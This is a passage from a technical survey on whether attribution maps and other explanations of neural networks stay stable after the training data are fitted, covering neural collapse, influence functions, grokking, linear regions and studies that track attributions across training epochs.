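Neural collapse does not guarantee that Grad-CAM maps also become regular, although it does constrain their totals and weights. Many image networks, including ResNets, average each final feature map $A^k$ over its $N$ positions to get a feature $h_k$, and compute the logit of class $c$ as $\sum_k w_{ck} h_k$ plus a constant. Grad-CAM's weight for $A^k$ is then $w_{ck}/N$, and its scores add up to $\sum_k w_{ck} h_k$ before the method removes negative values. Neural collapse makes this total nearly equal for all training images of a class, and Grad-CAM's weights settle as the output weights do.

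But averaging over positions discards location. Feature maps with the values $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 4)$ at four positions have the same average. Two images that differ only in this way have identical last-layer features, but Grad-CAM highlights opposite corners. Collapse is also not evidence that the highlighted region contains the right object, since the average features of the class "frog" might partly describe ponds. Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of collapse, but they are referring to the simple geometry of the classifier, not to attribution maps.

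Collapse is also less complete outside the last layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) finds some collapse in most hidden layers, usually increasing with depth. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) compares patterns of connectivity between units in each layer and finds that they vary more within each class as training continues, even while the last-layer features collapse. Small differences can carry information even in the last layer, and *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) reports that finer structure within a class can coexist with collapse.

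The evidence is even weaker for new images, which are usually the ones that need explaining. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 whose features collapse on the training set but not on the test set. It also describes settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance. Other researchers have found that collapse extends to test images, so the result may depend on the setup or on how strictly one defines collapse.

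### Attribution to training examples

Some explanations score training examples instead of input features. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if training example $z_i$ were absent:

$$I(z_i, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

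The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It converts a small change in an example's weight into a change in the parameters.

The formula contains the example's own loss gradient, which causes problems at interpolation. Under squared loss, that gradient is proportional to the residual and vanishes once the model fits the example exactly. With cross-entropy and two classes, it is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labelled class, which shrinks a thousandfold as $p$ rises from $0.9$ to $0.9999$.

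Removing a training example can change the model's prediction even when the example's gradient has almost vanished. In the linear example with 10,000 irrelevant features, adding a tiny ridge penalty of $0.01\|w\|^2$ to the summed squared error gives $H$ an inverse. For an example whose label noise is 1, the residual $r$ is only about 0.001, and the influence function predicts that removing the example changes the prediction at that input by about 0.001. The actual change is $hr/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the leverage, the rate at which the fitted value changes with its own label. Since $1-h$ is also about 0.001, the actual change is about 1. The influence function leaves out the division by $1-h$, so its estimate is about a thousand times too small.

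The matrix $H$ causes another difficulty. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, a condition neural networks often violate. A surface of zero-loss solutions violates it because the loss is flat along the surface. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) emphasises that the theory allows many minima as long as each is isolated, and extends it to non-isolated minima. Practical versions usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, which makes it invertible but does not restore the missing loss gradients.

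Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the effect of vanishing gradients the "low-loss penalty" and demonstrate it with an easy test. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without the added zeros classified them almost at random, so the 150 examples determined the prediction.

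Across 30 trained networks, no standard method consistently placed these digits among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks had learned the digits so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on the photographs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalised influence, replaces each gradient with a unit vector in the same direction. For influence functions this gives

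$$\tilde{I}(z_i, z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)\|}$$

The formula does not normalise the test gradient, whose length would only rescale all the scores. After renormalisation, the top five examples were consistently digits, and a standard measure of how well the ranking separated digits from photographs improved by up to 25 times.

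Another method, TracIn by Pruthi and colleagues, uses checkpoints from the whole of training, including those from before the model had fitted the example. It multiplies the training and test gradients at each checkpoint, weights the products by the learning rate and adds them up. The renormalised version uses the cosine similarity of the gradients instead, so one checkpoint with large gradients can't dominate the total. This version performed best in the digits test.

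Renormalisation also helped without planted examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a chosen test image, retrained 20 networks and counted how many misclassified that test image. Across five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the renormalised rankings did at least as well as the originals at every removal level. Normalising each layer's gradient separately usually worked best, because the first and last layers otherwise contributed most of the gradient's length.

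An earlier method, *RelatIF* (2020), divides the influence score by the size of the parameter change that the training example causes, $\|H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)\|$. Plain influence functions tended to select atypical or misclassified examples that had little to do with the test input, while the relative scores selected more closely related ones. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that RelatIF requires extra calculations with $H$, which renormalised influence avoids. Similar corrections are common for language models. *Influcoder* (2026) uses the cosine similarity of gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a data-selection method, LESS, that also uses cosine similarity, so that the gradient size of long answers doesn't determine the ranking.

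These normalised scores no longer estimate how much a prediction would change without the example. In the linear example, removing a training point with label noise of 2 shifts the prediction at that input about 200 times as much as removing one with noise of 0.01, but normalisation gives both gradients the same length. Under squared loss, the normalised gradient also keeps the sign of the residual. When the residual is almost zero, a tiny parameter change can flip that sign and make an apparently helpful example appear harmful. At exact interpolation, the squared-loss gradient is zero, so it has no direction to normalise. Cross-entropy with two classes avoids the sign flip because $1-p$ is always positive.

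## When the explanation changes after the training data are fitted

A network can keep changing how it computes its answers after its training error reaches zero. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but learns to predict new data only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table hardly rose before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracies rose closer together.

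### What changes in a modular-addition network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

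The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns the first number, $a$, into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for the second number, $b$. The middle layers then apply the identity $\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$, with $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and its counterpart for the sine. This gives them the cosine and sine of the summed angle. From these, the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

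$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine peaks at the right answer. The network used five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$, and one would hardly be enough. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 would still score 99.8% of the maximum. With all five, equally weighted, it scores 28%.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

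Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits. The excluded loss is the training loss with only those five removed.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
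|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

At epoch 1,400 the network gets its training answers right without using the five frequencies. By epoch 9,400 it relies on them for the same answers, although training and test loss have changed little in between. Weight decay probably causes this shift, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. During cleanup, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution.

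An attribution map over the input could show none of this. The input consists of two numbers and an equals sign, and a memorised answer depends on both numbers just as a calculated one does. A map that divides the credit equally between them could look the same at epochs 1,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues did not compute such maps, but the example is a reason not to treat a stable input map as evidence that the network still computes its answers the same way. Only an explanation in terms of frequencies or internal units would reveal the change.

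The progress measures are also of limited use during training. Researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). At epoch 5,000, researchers could not have used the restricted loss to decide whether to continue training, because they would not have known which five frequencies to keep.

Changes also continue after the jump in test accuracy. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions it uses. In fully connected networks trained on modular arithmetic, the rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. In transformers, the rank at grokking was about 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

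Even the improvement in test accuracy can be temporary. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on part of MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay made the fall smaller.

### Attribution to parameters, examples and steps

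Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, offer a more general way to trace such changes. Suppose training step $s$ moves the parameters from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. The output for an input $x$ then changes by

$$f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x) - f_{\theta_s}(x) = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s(t)}(x)\,dt\right)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$$

where $\theta_s(t)$ runs along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. This is integrated gradients with parameters in place of input features. The step itself is a sum of contributions from individual training examples, plus one from weight decay. Multiplying out gives a score for every combination of parameter, training example and step, and all the scores together add up to the change in output since the start of training.

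In practice, one has to approximate the integral. With 100 points per step, the scores reproduced every classification by a transformer trained on modular addition, but with ten points they reproduced only 75%.

That transformer fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. During memorisation, the output layer had the most influence. The attention and first linear layers then became more influential, and their scores developed a cyclic pattern that matched the arithmetic. Finally, the embedding and output layers adapted to the representation in the middle layers, and weight decay had a larger effect. Eichin and colleagues therefore describe the last phase as an alignment of the outer layers, which they add to Nanda and colleagues' account that memorised components disappear.

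Swapping layers between networks supports this interpretation. Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention and first linear layers into a new network and started all its other layers from random values. The new network generalised within 200 steps, with no separate memorisation phase. Giving intermediate checkpoints the embedding and output layers from the end of training also improved their predictions, while other combinations made them worse.

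The swaps are better evidence of which layers matter than the scores, which track the path that training took and are not designed as causal explanations. The run also stopped as soon as test accuracy reached 100%, so it could not include later changes like those in Truong's networks. The method does not score input features, so it can show that a network's internal workings have changed, but not whether an attribution map would change too.

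### Linear regions in image classifiers

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that image classifiers can become more robust to adversarial examples after their test accuracy has levelled off. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched its ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. They call this delayed robustness, and they also observed it in other convolutional networks, in fully connected networks on MNIST and in a small language model.

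Their explanation concerns the geometry of ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the boundaries where units switch divide the input space into regions. Within a region $\omega$ the network is exactly linear:

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega$$

Humayun and colleagues estimated how many boundaries lie near an image by placing a small frame of points around it and counting the units that were on at some points and off at others. This count, the local complexity, typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. In the last phase, the boundaries moved away from the training and test images and gathered near the decision boundary between classes.

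The input gradient of a logit is a row of $A_\omega$, so it is constant within a region and can jump where a unit switches. Once the boundaries have moved away from an image, small changes to the image do not change its gradient, so input sensitivity should fall.

While the boundaries are moving, however, the map for a fixed image can change abruptly. For example, if training moves $b$ from 0.49 to 0.51 in $f(x) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - b)$, the output at $(1, 0.5)$ changes only from 1.01 to 1.00, but the gradient changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The boundary has crossed the point, so feature 2 disappears from the map. Epoch-to-epoch drift could therefore be high during this phase even if training and test accuracy stay flat. Humayun and colleagues did not measure this drift.

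A large linear region does not guarantee a clean map either. The linear regression model with 10,000 irrelevant features has a single region covering the whole input space, yet 92% of its squared gradient is on those features. Robustness also does not guarantee a clean map. Within a linear region, the damage an attack can do depends on the size of the gradient, so robustness limits that size relative to the gap between the logits but does not determine which pixels the gradient highlights.

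Humayun and colleagues used an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, which can fail simply because the gradient has become too small to compute. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and still found that robustness rose as local complexity fell. They attribute the movement of the boundaries to a few extremely large activations, which resemble the outsized unit that grew as test loss recovered in Kubo and colleagues' largest network. In a small language model, setting the four largest activations to zero almost quadrupled local complexity and cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. But zeroing the large ones also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so some of the lost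 robustness may reflect general damage to the model.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, limits how widely the result applies. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. They show that batch normalisation pulls the boundaries towards the training data. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that the local complexity measure requires tuning for each architecture and strictly applies only to piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU.

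### Grokking compared with benign overfitting

When a grokking network first fits its training data, its poor test accuracy is a clear sign that it has not found the general rule. A benignly overfitted network lacks this sign because it already predicts well at that point. Delayed robustness is a closer parallel to benign overfitting than grokking is, because it begins after test accuracy has levelled off. Drift along the surface of zero-loss solutions can also change a model without changing its accuracy.

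The labels also differ. In modular addition they are all correct, so the network can replace its memorised answers with a rule that gives the same answers. No general rule reproduces random labelling errors, so a network that continues to fit them has to keep some memorised components however long it trains. This rules out a complete cleanup like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network. Label noise may also delay the movement of region boundaries. When Humayun and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled digits, the boundaries moved away later when there were more digits to memorise.

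### Small tasks and weight decay

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets, and that researchers produce it elsewhere by starting from unusually large weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Grokking therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task, and an ordinary image classifier probably won't show a sudden late jump in test accuracy.

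Weight decay can drive a late change of method, but switching it off does not guarantee that the network has stopped changing. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and smaller amounts made the delay much longer. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and Humayun and colleagues used none outside their MNIST experiments.

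The timing is also unpredictable. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that four of five two-layer networks differing only in their random seed took between 20,000 and 210,000 steps to generalise after fitting the data. The fifth had not generalised after 400,000 steps, and neither had any of the four-layer networks. Waiting a fixed number of epochs after training error reaches zero therefore does not ensure that the explanation has stopped changing.

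### Evidence from larger models

A larger network can also change late in training on the same kind of task. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that the attention heads of a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters reorganised between steps 1,000 and 100,000 as it learned modular arithmetic. This addresses the objection about model size but not the one about artificial tasks.

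Language models trained on ordinary text are a more realistic test, but they are trained on most of their data only once and never reach zero training error. Researchers can instead ask whether the models' internal workings keep changing after the loss on some examples, or the accuracy on some task, has levelled off.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each input through some of its sub-networks, called experts. They selected training examples whose loss had become low and stayed low. The routes of different examples through the experts kept growing more alike, especially in the early layers, but diverged in the last layer.

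Li, Fan and Zhou also report that benchmark scores rose after the model had memorised related training data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. This weakens the comparison with grokking but not the routing result, which did not depend on benchmark scores.

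Muckatira and colleagues found in an experiment that small language models learned grammatical contrasts sooner when the relevant phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. The lag on other phrases occurred within the first 2,000 training steps, so it is evidence of delayed generalisation but not of a late change in a well-trained model.

Fahradyan and colleagues also saw signs of an earlier change in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Local complexity fell and robustness rose relatively early in pretraining. The researchers suggest that the much larger dataset makes the change happen sooner. If so, late changes may be more likely in long training on a small dataset than in large-scale pretraining.

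The most direct evidence about attributions comes from Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They used a crosscoder, which learns one shared set of internal features for several checkpoints, so they could follow each feature through training. At each checkpoint, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to choosing the correct verb form.

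In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level up to 286 billion. Many of the most important features were the same at both points, but others mattered almost exclusively at one. For instance, a detector of compound nouns had all its measured effect at 4 billion tokens, while a detector of prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. The model therefore partly changed how it performed the task, though its accuracy stayed about the same.

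These scores cover features in one middle layer and depend on how well the crosscoder represents the model's activations. Bayazit and colleagues did not test whether attributions to the input words also changed.

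## Studies that track attribution maps from epoch to epoch

The most direct way to test whether attribution maps stay stable in a benignly overfitted network is to train it on data with some wrong labels, continue long after it has fitted every label, and compare its maps from epoch to epoch. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers have tracked maps through short runs or through training on correct labels, and related quantities through longer runs with some wrong labels.

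Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that methods built to explain a single checkpoint, such as the finished model, can't justify claims about what changed inside a model between checkpoints.

### Maps in the early epochs

An attribution map should change early in training, and sometimes one can check that it improves. In the curve-sorting network of *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, the input gradient gradually concentrated on the inputs indexed by primes below about 2,000, where the averages of the two classes differ most clearly. However, each epoch's average map for a class covers the held-out curves that the network assigns to that class at that epoch, so some of the change may come from averaging over different curves.

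*COSE* (2023) proposes a score for attribution methods and requires a good method's maps to change between the model's first epoch and its final state, because a map unaffected by training can't be describing the model. The requirement doesn't specify how much a faithful map should change after the model has fitted its data, and nobody knows this in advance.

Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, a workshop paper from 2023, compared a model that fitted the FashionMNIST clothing images well with one that slightly overfitted CIFAR-10. They computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps during training, on both seen and unseen images, and reduced them to two numbers. The norm measures the overall size of the scores. The entropy measures how widely a map spreads them:

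$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total. A map that puts everything on one pixel has an entropy of zero.

In the version published in 2025, Terzieva and colleagues report that attributions grew larger and their entropy fell, whether or not the model generalised well. The growth may have little to do with the quality of the maps. LRP scores are shares of the output value, so if training doubles a logit without changing anything else, it doubles every score. The fall in entropy is more informative because entropy doesn't depend on overall scale. In the linear example with 10,000 irrelevant features, fitting the noise spreads the map over more features, which would raise the entropy rather than lower it. But a slightly overfitted model may have fitted too little noise to show this.

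Neither the norm nor the entropy depends on which pixels a map highlights. The maps $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ have the same norm and entropy, so both measures could stay constant while the attribution moved from one end of the image to the other.

Terzieva and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations between these measures and the models' performance, and the correlations did depend on whether the model overfitted. The shape of the loss curve is enough to explain this difference, even if the maps behaved identically in both models. If the norm rises at each of six epochs while validation loss falls throughout, their correlation is −1. If validation loss instead falls for three epochs and then climbs most of the way back, with ranks 6, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the correlation is about zero.

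The Grad-CAM measures were too volatile to give significant results. The study also can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of the dataset, since only the CIFAR-10 model overfitted. Terzieva and colleagues did not test training far beyond an exact fit, and they list double descent as future work.

### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

Dhayalkar did compare maps epoch by epoch, in two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. He fine-tuned each for five epochs on two tasks from a standard benchmark: SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The attribution method was gradient times input, computed on the vectors that represent the tokens. He took absolute values and divided each by their sum, so that token $j$ in a text with scores $A_1, A_2, \dots$ gets the share

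$$\tilde A_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\sum_k |A_k|}$$

From these shares he computed the epoch-to-epoch drift $D_t$ on a probe set of 500 validation examples, using Spearman correlation. Dhayalkar then defines the Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP) as the first epoch $t$ at which the average drift over a window of $w$ epochs, starting at $t$, is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{D_t + D_{t+1} + \dots + D_{t+w-1}}{w} \le \tau, \qquad \tau = \text{the median of } D_2, \dots, D_T$$

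Here $T$ is the number of epochs. Dhayalkar used a window of two and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The RSP was epoch 3 in every run, for both models and both tasks. Validation accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points between epoch 3 and its peak. He concludes that the models' evidence settled early, while accuracy was still improving slightly.

But with these settings, any steadily falling drift curve gives an RSP of 3. Five epochs yield four drift values, $D_2 > D_3 > D_4 > D_5$. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so $\tau = (D_3 + D_4)/2$. At epoch 2, the window average is $(D_2 + D_3)/2$, which is above $\tau$ because $D_2$ is larger than $D_4$. At epoch 3, the window average is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, which is $\tau$ itself, so the condition holds exactly. Two invented runs show how little the result depends on the amount of drift:

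| | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | $\tau$ | Window average at epoch 2 | Window average at epoch 3 | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps keep changing | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.385 | 3 |
| Maps settle quickly | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 3 |

The RSP is 3 whenever drift is highest at epoch 2 and epoch 3 is not the lowest, even if the curve doesn't fall steadily. A model whose maps change more at every epoch has a steadily rising curve and an RSP of 2, so it appears to stabilise earlier than either run in the table.

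The RSP of 3 in all 24 of Dhayalkar's runs does show that the maps changed most at epoch 2 or 3, because the formula gives 2 if drift is highest at epoch 4 or 5. This is useful, but much weaker than a finding of stabilisation. The drift values are better evidence than the RSP, and a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.1, would at least distinguish the two runs in the table.

Longer training would not solve the problem. For a steadily falling curve and an odd number of epochs, the formula always gives the middle epoch, $(T+1)/2$, which is epoch 51 in a run of 101 epochs and epoch 501 in a run of 1,001. This holds even for the logarithmic drift calculated earlier, where most of the remaining change is still to come. The threshold also depends on the last epoch's drift, so one can calculate the RSP only after training ends.

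Dhayalkar describes the RSP in words as the point after which drift remains low, which suggests that every value in the window should be below the threshold. That stricter rule has the same weakness, because it would give epoch 4 for any steadily falling curve.

Five epochs of fine-tuning is also much shorter than the training that benign overfitting involves. Dhayalkar reports validation accuracy but not training error, and notes that longer runs might have several periods of stability.

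### The shortcut-token test

In a further experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding an artificial token to the start of 80% of the training texts, with one token for each label. He left the validation texts unchanged. He then measured $M_t$, the average share of attribution on the added token, over 200 training texts that contained the shortcut. This share peaked near the RSP, which was again epoch 3 in every run, while validation accuracy remained fairly high.

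In this experiment, the map became more stable without becoming right. Stopping training near the RSP would have selected a model close to its greatest measured reliance on the shortcut. This conflicts with Dhayalkar's proposal that stopping near the RSP could preserve robustness because later training might shift the model towards brittle cues. He did not test the proposal on data outside the training distribution.

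Drift did not reveal the shortcut. The 500 texts in the drift probe set never contained the added tokens, so the drift curve could show only indirect effects. Adding such texts might not have helped much, because Spearman correlation uses only the order of the tokens. If the shortcut already ranks first with 30% of the attribution, its share can grow to 90% without changing any rank, and the drift is zero. $M_t$ did reveal the model's reliance on the shortcut, but computing it requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

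Peak validation accuracy was also roughly 1 to 4 percentage points lower with the shortcut than without it. In practice, though, someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have no run without it for comparison.

### Maps that miss a growing reliance

A map can also stay the same because the attribution method is insensitive to a change in the model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using data they had modified so that they knew what a correct map should show. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse. They then replaced the labels at random and altered every photograph whose new label was positive by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark.

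After this, the birds carry no information about the labels, and a model that ignores the alteration would average only 50% test accuracy. A model that uses the alteration on a share $q$ of the images and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of $0.5 + 0.5q$. By this calculation, a model with 75% accuracy uses the alteration on half the images, and one with 95% accuracy uses it on nine tenths. As test accuracy rises during training, the share of attribution on the altered region should rise too.

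Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random starting weights, and 70 of them exceeded 95% test accuracy. They computed attribution maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Only SHAP with the watermark showed a consistent increase across intermediate epochs. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was slight or noisy, although the networks had come to rely almost entirely on the alteration.

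Even in the fully trained networks, none of the methods consistently assigned nearly all the attribution to the altered region. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned it 69% of the attribution on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

Low drift can therefore mean that the model has stopped changing or that the method can't detect the change, and the drift curve alone doesn't distinguish the two. The experiment doesn't show what happens to maps after an exact fit. The alteration predicts the random labels perfectly, so the network can fit them without memorising anything, and they are not label noise in the relevant sense. Zhou and colleagues also plotted attribution against test accuracy, which would hide any slow change after accuracy had levelled off.

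### From transfer learning to full fine-tuning

In medical imaging, researchers often begin with a network trained on other images, train a new classifier on top of it, and then fine-tune all the layers. In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared attribution maps from the classifier-training and fine-tuning stages on a chest X-ray task with five classes. They used three convolutional networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and two methods related to Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and GradCAM++.

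The maps continued to highlight broadly the same anatomical area in all three networks. Their exact overlap changed much more, by an amount that depended on the architecture. Elangovan and Ting measured overlap by intersection over union, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. This measure is strict, since a highlighted square of 40 by 40 pixels that moves 20 pixels sideways may still cover the same part of the lung, but its overlap with the old square is only one third.

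Even when the networks' predictive performance had converged, their ranking by stability could reverse between LayerCAM and GradCAM++. A claim that one architecture has more stable explanations than another therefore needs to name the attribution method. The study compares two stages of training, not successive epochs, and the second stage changes layers that the first may have left unchanged. It shows that good predictions can coexist with a substantial change in the maps, but not whether the maps would have kept changing with further fine-tuning.

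A related experiment shows that a model can still rely on the wrong evidence after fine-tuning. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces a chest X-ray model's use of text annotations in the corners of images to one attention head. Before fine-tuning, the head read the annotations in 123 images. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of them, and the overall rate rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. The annotations correlate with how common disease is at the hospital that supplied the images, so using them lowers the training loss and fine-tuning does not discourage it. An attribution map that followed this head faithfully would have looked stable, which could have falsely reassured anyone checking the model.

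*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) studies updates made after training, when a model adapts to new, unlabelled images. It scores the stability of explanations from 0 to 1, where 1 means unchanged. One adaptation method, EATA, left the model's ranking accuracy (AUC) unchanged but lowered stability to 0.925. Another, T3A, left the explanations unchanged but lowered AUC by 0.134. Convolutional networks were affected more than transformers, which supports Elangovan and Ting's finding that architecture matters.

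### Adversarial training, where overfitting is harmful

During long adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy (its accuracy on attacked test images) usually peaks and then declines, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) tracked attributions through this decline in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*.

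Their attributions concern the features in the network's last hidden layer, not pixels. If $g(x)_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for image $x$ and $W_{ij}$ is its weight in the logit for class $i$, the feature's attribution is $g(x)_j W_{ij}$. They averaged these attributions over the attacked test images in each class and computed the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between every two classes. A high value means that the network uses many of the same features for both, as it might use wheels for cars and trucks. They then added up the positive similarities:

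$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so it can be at most 90. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with robust accuracy at its best at epoch 108, the results were:

| | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| CAS divided by 90 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |

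After the best checkpoint, the network made much less use of shared features, and its robust accuracy fell by about five percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that once the training loss is low, shared features make it harder to reduce further. Wheels help separate a car from a frog, but they also raise the logit for "truck", so the network can reduce its remaining loss by relying on features that only cars have. They proved that, in a simple linear model with three classes, training against strong enough attacks removes the shared features entirely, even though those features would help the model resist attacks on new data.

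Other comparisons fit this explanation. When training used stronger attacks, the network lost fewer shared features and less robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints. The two checkpoints differed little when the attack was weak or when the network learned from a teacher's probabilities instead of hard labels.

But shared features can't fully explain robustness, because the last checkpoint used fewer of them than the network at epoch 10 and was still more robust. Wei and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps in which the best checkpoint highlights most of a car, including its wheels, while the last highlights only the roof. These maps illustrate the idea well, but they come from images that only the last checkpoint misclassified under attack, so we can't judge from them how typical the change is.

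The same study contains one of the few observations of attributions late in a fairly long run of ordinary training. Wei and colleagues trained the network without attacks and computed the similarities on clean images at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200. The similarities were nearly identical at epochs 150 and 200. This is weak evidence of stability, because the measure compares different classes at one checkpoint rather than the same class across checkpoints. If the network switched to a different set of features in every class at once, all the similarities could stay the same. Class averages can also hide changes in the attributions for individual images. The study used the standard labels, without added noise.

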